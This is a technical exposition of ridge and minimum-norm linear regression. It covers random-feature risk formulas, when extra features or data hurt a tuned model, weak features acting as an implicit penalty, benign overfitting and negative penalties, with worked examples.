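Theorem 1 is a rigorous statement about the formula, but the formula's derivation is not rigorous because it relies on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Gaussian universality ansatz. The values of the eigenfunctions at a random input are uncorrelated, but they can depend on each other in complicated ways. The ansatz is that replacing these values, and the corresponding values for the random weights, with independent standard normal variables does not change the expected training and test errors.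 For real images, the eigenfunction values are not independent normal variables. The hope is that only means and variances matter for the expected errors, as often happens with large random matrices.

An experiment tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classes were merged into two groups, things people can ride (such as horses and trucks) and things they can't (such as cats and frogs), coded as +1 and −1. Models with between 10 and 10,000 random ReLU features were trained on 256 images with a wide range of penalties, and each setting was repeated 45 times. The eigenvalues and coefficients used for the predictions came from a kernel matrix for 30,000 images. The predicted training and test errors closely matched the measured ones, including the peak for small penalties. With the best penalty, measured test error fell steadily as the number of features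 grew.

This is good evidence for the formula, and 256 examples is far from a large-sample limit. But the theorem also concerns small differences in error between model sizes, and a match on average errors cannot confirm every one of them.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved that, with high probability, the risk of a fitted model differs from the formula's prediction by a relative error that typically shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. This confirmed a conjecture by Simon and colleagues. Because the error is relative to the risk, the guarantee remains useful when the risk is very small. It also does not depend on the dimension of the inputs or on a particular ratio between n and p.

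The main condition of Defilippis and colleagues replaces exact normality with a requirement that certain sums of squares and products of the eigenfunctions stay close to their averages. They call this condition restrictive and note that many nonlinear features do not satisfy it, although they expect it can be relaxed. The bounds also get worse as the penalty approaches zero, so they do not cover the minimum-norm interpolator. In simulations, the formula worked well in cases the proof does not cover, for example with 300 Fashion-MNIST images.

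Together, the two results extend Theorem 1 from the formula to actual models, except for an approximation error. In the example above, going from 10n to 100n features lowers the risk by about 5%, but with 256 examples, 1/√n alone is about 6%, before any constants. The guarantee is therefore too loose to show which of these two models is better on a given training set.

### How many features are enough

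Defilippis and colleagues studied problems in which the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients both shrink as powers of their rank. They found that, with a tuned penalty, risk can fall at the best rate as data grow without far more features than examples, even if adding features always helps.

When the eigenvalues are μₖ = 1/k² and the squared coefficients are cₖ² = 1/k³, the risk with noisy data and the best penalty falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), which is the best possible rate. About n^(1/3) random features are enough to reach it, whereas an earlier bound by Rudi and Rosasco required about n^(2/3). With a million examples, that means roughly 100 features instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

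Adding features beyond this number still lowers the risk, as Theorem 1 implies, but only by a constant factor. Very large tuned models therefore have only a limited advantage in problems like this one, and most of it is already present at model sizes far below the interpolation threshold.

### More samples and more features are different claims

Several other theorems on tuned ridge regression are about sample size, although they seem to be about model size because they describe how risk changes with the aspect ratio p/n.

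Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that more data never hurts tuned ridge regression when the features are Gaussian but correlated. In one of their simulations, 15 features had variance 10, another 15 had variance 1, and the signal lay almost entirely in one low-variance feature. As the sample grew, the unpenalised test error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30, while the tuned test error only fell.

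They could prove this for a different penalty, λbᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. A change of variables then makes the problem isotropic. (The paper prints the inverse of Σ, but its change of variables gives Σ.) The ordinary penalty λ‖b‖² was harder because the best value of nλ then changes with n.

Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the result for the ordinary penalty in the large-sample limit, without assuming that the response is linear in the features or that the features are Gaussian. Their proof considers the average of the minimum-norm fits to every subset of k of the n examples. In the limit, this average has the same risk as ridge regression on all n examples with a particular penalty, and smaller subsets correspond to larger penalties. Choosing the best k is therefore equivalent to choosing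 the best penalty.

Monotonicity is much easier to see for the subset averages. At a given subset size k, a larger data set gives more varied subsets to average over, which lowers the risk. It also allows larger values of k. The lowest risk over all k therefore cannot rise with more data, and the same must hold for tuned ridge. Simon and colleagues reach a similar result for growing n by a different method.

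Patil and colleagues extended the result to distribution shift, where the training and test data differ in the covariance of the inputs, the relationship between inputs and response, or both. In all these cases, the tuned risk does not rise as the sample grows, even if the analyst can choose negative penalties. They also found the expected pattern when they trained on 25 to 200 MNIST images and left some digits out of the test data.

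The theorem uses the best penalty for the shifted test data, which may not be possible to determine from the training data alone. The guarantee does not hold for a fixed penalty. For isotropic features and no shift, Patil and colleagues showed that the squared bias at any fixed λ rises with p/n until p/n = 1 + λ and then falls.

None of these results on p/n shows that adding features helps. As p/n changes, Patil and Du hold fixed the distribution of the feature variances, the way the signal is spread over them, and the signal-to-noise ratio. These assumptions are reasonable when the number of examples changes, but adding features to a given problem generally changes all three. In the projection example, the ratio of the signal the features can capture to the effective noise rises from 0.09 at p = 0.5n to 5 at p = 5n.

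The theorems that do cover model size all instead assume that the features are random draws of the same kind, so a new feature is, on average, as useful as those already in the model. This is not guaranteed when an analyst adds specific variables in a specific order, and an extra feature can then make even a tuned model worse.

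## Cases in which extra features or data hurt a tuned model

Even with the best penalty, extra features can raise the risk when they are less useful than those already in the model, and extra examples can raise it when some are much noisier than others.

### The cost of a useless feature

In the earlier case of 100 examples and 50 isotropic features, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, tuned ridge has a risk of 0.74. Adding features unrelated to the response doesn't change the length of the true coefficient vector or the noise, so the isotropic formulas still apply with a larger γ. The tuned risk rises to 1.79 with 50 added features, 3.11 with 150 and 4.19 with 450, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

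The damage comes from chance correlations. In a sample of 100, every useless feature correlates slightly with some of the useful ones. Splitting a coefficient among correlated features lowers the sum of squared coefficients, so ridge regression moves some weight from useful features to useless ones. New examples don't share these chance correlations, so predictions get worse. The best value of nλ rises from 10 with 50 features to 100 with 500, but the larger penalty only limits the harm, because it applies to every feature and so shrinks the useful coefficients too.

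### Features in order of usefulness

Real features are rarely either useful or useless. An analyst often starts with the most promising ones and adds weaker ones later. Hastie and colleagues model this with independent features of equal variance, of which the analyst observes only the first p. Let κ be the share of the total signal r² that those p features carry. They let the remaining share, the approximation bias, shrink as a power of the model size:

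1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a).

The number of features outside the model does not matter and can be infinite. With a = 2, the first n features carry 75% of the signal and the next n carry only another 14%.

As in the projection model, the missing signal acts as extra noise, so the effective noise variance is σ̃² = σ² + r²(1 − κ). The best penalty is λ* = γσ̃²/(r²κ), and the tuned risk is

r²(1 − κ) + σ̃²γm(−λ*),

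where m is the same average of 1/(d + λ) as before. The table gives the values for 100 examples, a = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

| Features p | Signal left out | Average squared coefficient | Effective degrees of freedom | Tuned ridge risk | Minimum-norm risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.22 | 0.056 | 28 | 3.46 | 5.44 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.038 | 47 | 3.24 | infinite |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.022 | 66 | 3.54 | 4.33 |
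| 500 | 0.14 | 0.010 | 78 | 4.24 | 4.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 81 | 4.60 | 4.62 |

The tuned risk is lowest at just under 100 features and then rises towards 5. The minimum-norm risk has a lowest value of 4.59 below the threshold, at about 20 features, but falls to 4.09 above it, at about 275. The best model without a penalty is therefore overparameterised here, while the best tuned model is near the threshold. Tuning doesn't make up for a badly chosen size, since tuned ridge with 500 features has a higher risk than the interpolator with 275.

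Tuned ridge improves on predicting zero by the effective degrees of freedom times the average squared coefficient of the features in the model, which explains the tuned column. In the projection model that average is the same at every size, so the improvement grows with the degrees of freedom. Here the later features are weaker and lower the average. Going from 100 to 200 features raises the degrees of freedom by 40% but lowers the average squared coefficient by 41%, so the improvement shrinks from 1.76 to 1.46. The degrees of freedom cannot exceed 100, so beyond some size the improvement must shrink as the average keeps falling.

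Hastie and colleagues suggest that analysts who use a substantial penalty should put the model as close to γ = 1 as possible. They found that the risk of tuned ridge reaches its minimum closer to γ = 1 as the signal-to-noise ratio grows. But the location of the minimum also depends on a, the rate at which the features lose their usefulness. With the same signal and noise, their formula puts the minimum near γ = 1.4 for a = 1 and near γ = 0.6 for a = 5. Analysts using tuned ridge therefore have no general reason to prefer γ = 1, though they don't need to avoid it, since the risk has no peak there.

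This result depends on the order of the features. If the same features were added in random order, the average squared coefficient would stay roughly constant and enlarging the model would keep helping.

### More data with uneven noise

Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a problem in which a second training example makes tuned ridge worse. There are two features, and each example has a 1 in one of them and a 0 in the other. With probability 0.98, the 1 is in the first feature and the response is exactly 1. With probability 0.02, the 1 is in the second feature and the response is pure noise, either +20 or −20 with equal chance. The best predictor is linear, with true coefficients (1, 0).

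With the best penalty, the expected test error rises from just under 8.157 with one training example to just over 8.179 with two. The best λ rises from 0.167 to 0.321 on the scale used here. The increase in test error looks tiny because the unpredictable ±20 responses contribute 8 to the error in both cases. The risk, which excludes that contribution, rises from 0.157 to 0.179, or by about 14%.

With one training example, the model learns the first coefficient 98% of the time. That feature has no noise, so a repeat adds no information. But a second example roughly doubles the chance that the training set contains a ±20 response, from 2% to 4%. Such a response produces a large, wrong second coefficient, and the training set is very unlikely to contain another that cancels it. Without a penalty, the risk would rise from 0.18 with one example to 0.32 with two. Tuning λ removes most of this increase,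 but not all, because a λ large enough to suppress the second coefficient also shrinks the first.

The conflict is easier to see in a milder version, where the two kinds of example are equally likely and the noisy response is ±10. Even if the analyst can choose the best λ for each training set, the expected risk rises from 0.25 with one example to 0.37 with two. With one example there is no conflict, because λ = 0 is best if the example is clean and an infinite λ is best if it is noisy. With two examples, half of all training sets contain one of each kind, and the same λ must be used for both.

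In the usual proof, a new example strengthens the fit in every direction and has the same noise variance as the others. Here the noise variance is 0 for most examples and 400 for a few, and the features are far from Gaussian. This construction doesn't contradict the theorem of Patil and Du, which holds in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow together. It proves that exceptions exist, but it was presumably tuned to produce one, and it leaves unclear how large the effect is in larger problems with uneven noise.

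### A peak under a fixed penalty

Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, found a peak in test error that remains under a ridge penalty and lies below the interpolation threshold, where there are more examples than features. In their model the signal lies along one direction of the feature space, and each of the p observed features includes independent noise of variance 1/p. The response depends only on the signal and has no added noise.

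They fixed the number of features and a penalty μ² (which is nλ here), then varied the number of examples. For large p, the test error has a local maximum at

γ = 1/(1 + μ²).

With 1,000 features and μ = 1, the peak is at 2,000 examples, so increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 2,000 makes the fit worse. Simulations with μ = 0.1, 1 and 2 matched the formula. Earlier studies of ridge regression had found that a penalty lowers the peak without moving it. Li and Sonthalia attribute the shift to the penalty's effect on how the responses align with the singular vectors of the data.

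This is not an exception to the results on tuned ridge, because Li and Sonthalia held μ fixed and did not tune it. For large p their formula simplifies. Relative to the lowest attainable test error, the error is

½[1 + K/√(K² − 4γ)], with K = 1 + γ(1 + μ²).

At the peak, the expression equals 5.5 for μ = 0.1, 1.21 for μ = 1 and 1.06 for μ = 2. For μ = 1, it equals 1.17 at γ = 1, so the extra 1,000 examples raise the error by only about 3%. The expression falls as μ grows at every γ, so in a large problem the best penalty is larger than any fixed μ, and the peak flattens out.

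The evidence that extra features cause such a peak is even weaker. When Li and Sonthalia fixed 1,000 examples and varied the number of features, a peak appeared with μ = 0.1 but not with 0.2 or 0.5. The predicted location for μ = 0.1 is γ ≈ 0.99, almost the same as that of the ordinary interpolation peak.

### Penalising directions unequally

Useless features and uneven noise hurt a tuned model largely because the same λ applies to every direction. This can also make λ hard to choose. *Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) studies ridge regression with many more examples than features and shows that the risk, plotted against 1/λ, is a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each feature. If the features have very different scales, the curves reach their lowest points at different penalties, and the sum can have two valleys. Adjusting the penalty for each feature lines up these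 lowest points and gives a lower risk than the best single penalty.

The general form of this remedy is to minimise

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λbᵀWb,

where W is a matrix of weights. With W equal to the identity, this is ordinary ridge regression. If W is diagonal, feature j has its own penalty λWⱼⱼ, which has the same effect as dividing the feature by √Wⱼⱼ and then using an equal penalty.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derived the best W in the large-sample limit among weightings that share the principal directions of the features. When λ is also tuned, the best weight for a direction is the inverse of the expected squared true coefficient along it, so directions with stronger coefficients are penalised less. This weight does not depend on the noise level or the variance of the features. In Bayesian terms, this W corresponds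 to a normal prior with the correct variances. In their simulations, it had the lowest risk at every aspect ratio they plotted.

Without a ridge penalty, the best weighting is more complicated because the weights alone have to control both bias and variance. Wu and Xu show that, for the exact fit that minimises bᵀWb, weights equal to the inverse squared coefficients minimise the bias, while weights equal to the feature variances minimise the variance. The best weights are generally a compromise that depends on the noise.

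In the example of features with declining usefulness, adding features lowers the risk again under Wu and Xu's weighting. Their formula gives a risk of 3.03 with 100 features, 2.88 with 200 and 2.86 with 500, while the risk under a tuned equal penalty rises from 3.24 to 3.54 to 4.24. In the two-feature counterexample, an infinite penalty on the noisy feature and none on the clean one would reduce the risk to 0.02 with one training example and 0.0004 with two.

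Choosing the best penalty weights requires knowing the typical size of the true coefficients in each direction, but the regression is supposed to estimate those coefficients. Wu and Xu acknowledge that this is hard to learn from data. The feature covariance matrix Σ is easier to estimate because it doesn't require responses. If only Σ is available, the best weight for a direction is the inverse of the average squared coefficient among directions with the same variance. This still requires some idea of how coefficient size varies with feature variance. If the two are unrelated, the rule gives ordinary ridge regression. Otherwise, Wu and Xu suggest using a power of Σ as the weighting matrix and choosing the exponent by cross-validation. Some powers of Σ beat ordinary ridge in their simulations.

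Nakkiran and colleagues proved that more data never hurts under the penalty λbᵀΣb when the features are Gaussian, but this penalty can have a higher risk than ordinary tuned ridge. It requires knowing Σ but not the coefficients. Suppose γ = 2, the noise variance is 1, half the features have variance 1.9 and the other half 0.1, all the coefficients have the same average square, and the total variance of the signal is 5. Ordinary tuned ridge then has a risk of 2.11. The Σ penalty has a risk of 3.11, the same as for isotropic features, because it cancels the differences in variance that ordinary ridge uses to favour the more informative features. Wu and Xu's rule gives the Σ penalty only when the squared coefficients are inversely proportional to the variances, so that every principal direction contributes equally to the response.

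## How excess features act as a penalty of their own

A very large minimum-norm model can come close to tuned ridge because many weak features together shrink the fit, much as a ridge penalty does. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found this effect when predicting ten clinical measurements from gene expression in 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes as features, ridge regression needed a clearly positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, a penalty close to zero was best or nearly best for nine of the ten measurements.

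### Weak features as a ridge penalty

Start from any linear model with feature matrix X and append P random features with mean zero and small variance v, independent of each other and from one example to the next. Put them in an n × P matrix U. The minimum-norm fit of the enlarged model gives the original features the coefficients

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + UUᵀ)⁻¹y.

Each diagonal entry of UUᵀ is a sum of P squares that average v, so it is close to Pv. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of P products of unrelated numbers, which largely cancel, and its typical size is only v√P. When P is large, UUᵀ is therefore close to Pv times the identity matrix, and the coefficients become

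Xᵀ(XXᵀ + PvI)⁻¹y.

This equals the ridge solution (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the weak features supply the penalty λ = Pv/n. Kobak and colleagues proved that the coefficients converge to the ridge solution as P grows with Pv held fixed.

The enlarged model still fits the training data exactly, because the weak features together fit the residual that ridge regression leaves on each training example. The weak features have almost no effect on predictions for new examples, because their values there are unrelated to those in the training set. These predictions therefore also converge to those of ridge regression.

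Suppose that n = 100 and the original model has 100 isotropic features, with r² = 2 and σ² = 1. Without a penalty this model sits at the interpolation threshold, and its large-sample risk is infinite. The best penalty is γ/SNR = 0.5, which brings the risk down to 1. Now append 10,000 useless features of variance 0.005 instead of setting a penalty. Here Pv = 50, so they supply λ = 50/100 = 0.5, and the minimum-norm risk is 1.007. (This figure comes from the single-equation formula that Simon and colleagues built on, which applies to any fixed set of features.)

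The match is slightly off because UUᵀ is only roughly a multiple of the identity. Its eigenvalues run from about 40 to 60, so the penalty ranges from about 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the direction. The match is worse with fewer, stronger features of the same total variance. The risk is 1.07 with 1,000 features of variance 0.05, and 1.36 with 200 features of variance 0.25.

Kobak and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 64 examples and 50 useful features, for which the best penalty was about 0.48. They added random features whose total variance matched that penalty. The error rose as the number of features approached 64 and then fell. About 200 random features were enough to bring the error close to that of tuned ridge.

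Adding too many weak features makes the implicit penalty too large. With 40,000 features of variance 0.005, it is 2, four times the best value, and the risk rises to 1.23. An explicit penalty adds to the implicit one, so the best explicit penalty is the usual optimum minus the implicit part, as *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives. With 4,000 weak features it would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With 40,000 it would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the next section covers negative penalties.

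### Bounds for any pattern of variances

Real features rarely divide into useful strong ones and useless weak ones. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) bounds the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator for any pattern of feature variances. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) extends the bounds to ridge regression and sharpens the bias term. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) restates these bounds on the scale used here.

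Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, the uncorrelated directions of highest to lowest variance, and let βᵢ be the true coefficient along direction i. The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which

λ + (1/n) Σ μᵢ ≥ c μₖ₊₁, with the sum over i > k.

Here c is a constant that depends only on how heavy-tailed the features are. The cut-off separates a head of k* strong directions from a tail of weak ones. The total penalty is

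λ̃ = λ + (1/n) Σ μᵢ, with the sum over i > k*,

which is the explicit penalty plus the implicit one from the tail. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the risk is, up to constant factors, the sum of

bias: λ̃² Σ βᵢ²/μᵢ (over i ≤ k*) + Σ μᵢβᵢ² (over i > k*)

variance: (σ²/n) [k* + Σ μᵢ²/λ̃² (over i > k*)].

The first bias term comes from shrinking the strong coefficients. The second is the entire signal in the tail, because the model learns almost nothing there. Each strong direction adds σ²/n to the variance, as in ordinary least squares, and the tail adds less if its feature variance is spread over many directions.

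Suppose there are 100 examples, ten features of variance 1 that carry all the signal, and 10,000 useless features of variance 0.005. With no explicit penalty, k* = 10 for any c between 1 and 100, and λ̃ = 0.5. The bounds give a squared bias of 0.25r² and a variance of 0.11σ², including 0.01σ² from the tail. The single-equation formula gives 0.13r² and 0.05σ², so the bounds are too high by a factor of about two here. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives a risk of 0.69, most of it bias.

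Reducing the variance of the weak features to 0.0002 lowers the total penalty to 0.02 and the bias term to 0.0004r². The variance term stays at 0.11σ², because P weak features of equal variance contribute (n/P)σ² to it, whatever that variance is. The risk is now 0.12, against 0.11 for tuned ridge on the ten strong features alone. The difference is small even though the model fits 100 noisy responses exactly, because the noise sits in 10,000 coefficients that barely affect new predictions.

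The explicit penalty λ enters the bounds only through the cut-off and λ̃. If the tail already provides a large penalty, adding a smaller positive λ at most doubles λ̃, which Tsigler and Bartlett note changes the bounds only by constant factors. If the tail provides much less penalty than is needed, tuning λ can lower the risk substantially.

### Which spectra make overfitting benign

Benign overfitting means that the risk tends to zero as data grow even though the model fits noisy responses exactly. With the largest variance fixed at 1, Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if the total variance is small compared with n, k* is small compared with n, and the tail's effective rank is large compared with n. The effective rank is

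R = (Σ μᵢ)² / Σ μᵢ², with both sums over i > k*.

The effective rank R equals the number of tail directions if they all have the same variance and is smaller if a few dominate. Noise alone adds at least a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R) to the excess risk, so the minimum-norm interpolator can predict well only if k*/n and n/R are both small.

Fast-decaying variances fail the test. If μₖ = 1/k², the tail beyond direction k sums to about 1/k. Dividing by n gives a penalty that exceeds 1/k² only when k is of the order of n, so no k much smaller than n passes. By the single-equation formula, when variances fall like k^(−α), noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the risk however large the sample. For 1/k², the interpolator's risk therefore never drops below σ², while the risk of tuned ridge tends to zero. Extra features cannot replace an explicit penalty here, because the model already has infinitely many.

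The formula also suggests that α must be close to 1. Bartlett and colleagues proved more precisely that, for fixed, infinite-dimensional data with variances k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which is barely fast enough decay for the total variance to be finite. Even then, the noise contribution shrinks slowly. For β = 2, their bounds imply that it falls like 1/ln n, so with a million examples it is still about 7% of σ², ignoring constants.

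Finite-dimensional data is much more favourable when its dimension grows faster than the sample size. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances that fall exponentially, like e^(−k/τ), and add a small floor ε to each of the first p directions. Overfitting is then benign if and only if p grows faster than n and the floor's penalty εp/n tends to zero, but not exponentially fast in n. If the floor is too low, about τ ln(n/(εp)) directions have variances above this penalty, and each adds σ²/n to the variance of the fit. The features that Kobak and colleagues append are a floor of this kind.

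These results assume fairly light-tailed features and the ordinary Euclidean norm, and may not carry over to other interpolators. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that, for interpolators that minimise the sum of absolute coefficients, results can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian features.

### Features that measure a few hidden variables

In the examples so far, the weak features were useless. Hastie and colleagues analyse a latent-space model in which every feature is useful, though no feature is accurate. Each example has d hidden (latent) variables z, uncorrelated and of variance 1, and the response is y = θᵀz + ξ, with noise ξ of variance σ_ξ². The analyst sees only p noisy readings of z,

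xⱼ = wⱼᵀz + uⱼ,

where wⱼ has length 1 and the measurement noise uⱼ has variance 1. The inputs then have d strong directions of variance 1 + p/d, along which all the signal lies, and p − d weak directions of variance 1.

Write Z for the n × d matrix of hidden variables. When p is large, the measurement noise contributes about p to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ, by the same argument as for the appended features, and

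XXᵀ ≈ (p/d)(ZZᵀ + dI).

The minimum-norm predictions thus approach those of ridge regression on the hidden variables themselves, with nλ = d.

The table gives large-sample values for 400 examples, 20 hidden variables, ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ_ξ² = 0.01. It shows test error on new responses because the part of y that the features cannot predict shrinks as p grows. No method can have a test error below 0.01, and always predicting zero gives 1.01.

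| γ | Best non-negative penalty λ | Tuned ridge test error | Minimum-norm test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.057 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The minimum-norm test error falls throughout the overparameterised range towards a limit of 0.013, whereas the best unpenalised model below the threshold, with about 180 features, has a test error of 0.20. The largest model is therefore best here, unlike in the isotropic case. Hastie and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, and also that the best penalty tends to zero at large γ even though the responses are noisy.

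The approximation above explains why. If the analyst could see the hidden variables, the best nλ would be dσ_ξ²/‖θ‖² = 0.2. The measurement noise already acts as a penalty of 20, so any further penalty does harm. This depends on the responses having fairly little noise. If σ_ξ² were larger than ‖θ‖², the implicit penalty would be too small, and a positive explicit penalty would help at any γ.

The values in the tuned column also fall, by a factor of four, and a penalty cannot explain this. Each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same 20 hidden variables, and averaging more measurements cancels more of the noise.

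### Counting effective parameters

Another argument is that models past the interpolation threshold get simpler as they grow. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, start from the fact that the minimum-norm fit with p > n features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n principal components of the training inputs. Only n coefficients are fitted to the training responses. The p − n "excess" features change the components, which depend only on the inputs.

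There are therefore two ways to add parameters, and Curth and colleagues varied them separately in the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they added components with the number of excess features fixed, but it only fell as they added excess features with the number of components fixed. The double-descent curve comes from adding components until p = n and excess features after that. By switching earlier, they could move or remove the peak, and by switching back and forth they produced several peaks. Decision trees behaved in the same way, with leaves per tree in place of components and the number of trees in place of excess features.

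They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. The prediction of a linear fit at an input x₀ is a weighted sum of the n training responses. Let s(x₀) be the vector of those weights. The effective number of parameters is

n × the average of ‖s(x₀)‖² over a chosen set of inputs.

On the training inputs, the effective parameter count equals the number of features, p, for ordinary least squares and the number of examples, n, for every interpolator, because an exact fit predicts each training response from itself. On new inputs, the count keeps changing past the interpolation threshold at p = n. For isotropic features, it tends to np/(n − p) below the threshold and n²/(p − n) above it. With 100 examples, the count is about 100 at p = 50, 900 at p = 90, 100 again at p = 200 and 11 at p = 1,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this count, the double-descent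 curves became U-shaped.

The two halves of the folded curve do not coincide, however. In the earlier projection example, where a model of size p receives a random p-dimensional projection of the input, models with 20 and 500 features both have an effective count of 25 when n = 100. Their minimum-norm test errors are 7.25 and 5.25. Models with 50 and 200 features both have a count of 100, with errors of 11 and 9. The larger model has less bias at the same count because it captures more of the signal. Curth and colleagues also observed a downward shift, along with a smaller effective count and less sensitivity to interpolation.

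Other authors object to the measure itself. For a fixed noise variance, the effective count on new inputs is the variance part of the risk multiplied by n/σ², so plotting error against it means plotting error against one of the error's own components. Allerbo and Schön (2026) make roughly this objection in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, and observe that such counts peak at p = n in linear regression because the test error does. They propose a measure that depends only on how similar the feature vectors of different inputs are. For isotropic normal features it is 1 − 1/p, which rises steadily with p, so switching to it rescales the horizontal axis but doesn't remove the peak.

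Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, side more with Curth and colleagues. They agree that the classical degrees of freedom do not distinguish a smooth exact fit from an erratic one, because they equal n for every interpolator. They instead measure a model's complexity by the number of features at which ordinary least squares would have the same gap between error on new examples and training error as the model does. This measure works for any prediction method and can include bias as well as variance. In a simulation with 100 examples and up to 300 features, it fell past the interpolation threshold, and the model that predicted best was overparameterised but had fairly low complexity.

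Effective dimensionality, a related count, measures how many directions in parameter space the data determine well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it rising to the interpolation threshold and then falling, for both an image-recognition network and a linear model. Curth and colleagues dispute this for linear regression, where they find that it does not fall once p > n. Linear algebra supports their finding if nothing else changes, because adding a feature never lowers a singular value of X. Effective dimensionality can fall only if the scale of the features or of the prior on the coefficients changes as the model grows.

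Both sides accept the test-error curves, and much of their dispute is about what "complexity" should mean. For choosing a model, the useful finding is that one axis needs careful tuning, while increasing the other usually helps or at least does no harm.

### What a tuned penalty can replace

If excess features work only as a penalty, a small model with a tuned penalty should do just as well. It did in the case of the appended random features, where tuned ridge on the original 100 features had a risk of 1, slightly below the 1.007 of the 10,100-feature model. The analyst can also change λ directly, whereas changing the implicit penalty means adding or dropping thousands of features.

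The same is roughly true of relevant features that stay in the tail, whose signal adds directly to the error. It can even understate the penalty's role. In the earlier example of features in declining order of usefulness, going from 100 to 200 features made the tuned model worse, so the implicit penalty caused all of the second descent over that range.

The inference fails when new features help the model represent the signal. *Double Descent* (2024) gives a small polynomial example in which the true curve is a symmetric quartic. Adding the useless cubic term brings the model to an exact fit and raises the prediction error. The quartic term then takes the model past the threshold and lowers the error again, because it belongs to the true curve. On this view, the second descent happens partly because the added features reduce underfitting.

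Comparing the tuned errors of the small and large models separates the penalty effect of extra features from their other benefits, because each model then has its best penalty. In the projection example, a tuned penalty could have supplied about six-sevenths of what the minimum-norm model gained by going from 2n to 5n features. In the latent-space example, going from γ = 1.5 to γ = 20 lowers the minimum-norm error by 0.113 and the tuned error by 0.041, so more than a third of the gain comes from information that no penalty on the smaller model could recover. Random features add a penalty and, as in the earlier example, also reduce the unevenness of a finite random draw.

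## When the best penalty is zero or negative

A tail of weak features can shrink the fit more than the problem requires, and ridge regression can remove the excess shrinkage only with a negative penalty. In the earlier example with 40,000 weak features, setting λ = −1.5 lowers the large-sample risk from 1.23 to 1.03, close to the 1.00 that tuned ridge achieves on the useful features alone.

When the best ridge penalty is at or near zero, interpolation may be either harmless or necessary. It is harmless if a positive penalty would improve prediction only slightly, as in benign overfitting. It is necessary if every fit with appreciable training error predicts clearly worse. Necessity is the stronger claim, and it depends on the target and the noise as well as the features.

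### Ridge regression below zero

The ridge formula b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still works for some negative λ. The shrinkage factor sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + nλ) is then greater than 1 in every direction. In the one-example case with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, where s² = 5, setting nλ = −1 gives b = (2.5, 1.25). The prediction is 6.25, so a negative penalty overshoots the training response.

When p > n and λ is negative, the ridge criterion has no minimum, so the formula cannot minimise it. In the small example, adding a large multiple of (1, −2) to b leaves the fit unchanged and makes λ‖b‖² as negative as we like. The formula still gives the minimiser within the row space of X, provided that nλ > −sⱼ² for the smallest non-zero sⱼ. At that limit, one coefficient becomes infinite.

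For isotropic features, the lower limit on the penalty in large samples is λ = −(√γ − 1)², which is −0.17 at γ = 2 and −4.7 at γ = 10. At γ = 1 the limit is zero, so the penalty cannot be negative. For correlated features, Wu and Xu multiply this limit by the smallest feature variance, which is safe but can be much too cautious. Patil and colleagues use an exact limit that can be much lower, and it is about −1.9 in the example with 40,000 weak features.

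### What decides the sign

Below the interpolation threshold, the best penalty is never negative if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Least squares is unbiased there, so a negative penalty adds bias and raises the variance in every direction. Patil and colleagues prove this in the large-sample limit without assuming that the response is linear in the features.

Above the threshold, the minimum-norm fit is already biased towards zero. A negative penalty can remove some of that bias at the cost of more variance, and whether the exchange pays depends on where the signal lies. In the notation of the random-feature formula, direction i has signal cᵢ², feature variance μᵢ and learnability Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + t). The sign condition of Patil and colleagues can be rearranged into

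Σcᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)²Lᵢ / [Σcᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ)² + σ²] > ΣLᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ) / ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ).

The left side of the inequality averages learnability over the signal that the model misses, counting noise as signal with zero learnability, and the right side averages it over the features. If the inequality holds at the t that corresponds to λ = 0, a slightly negative penalty gives lower risk than no penalty. If it also holds at every larger t, risk rises with λ for all positive λ, so the best penalty is negative.

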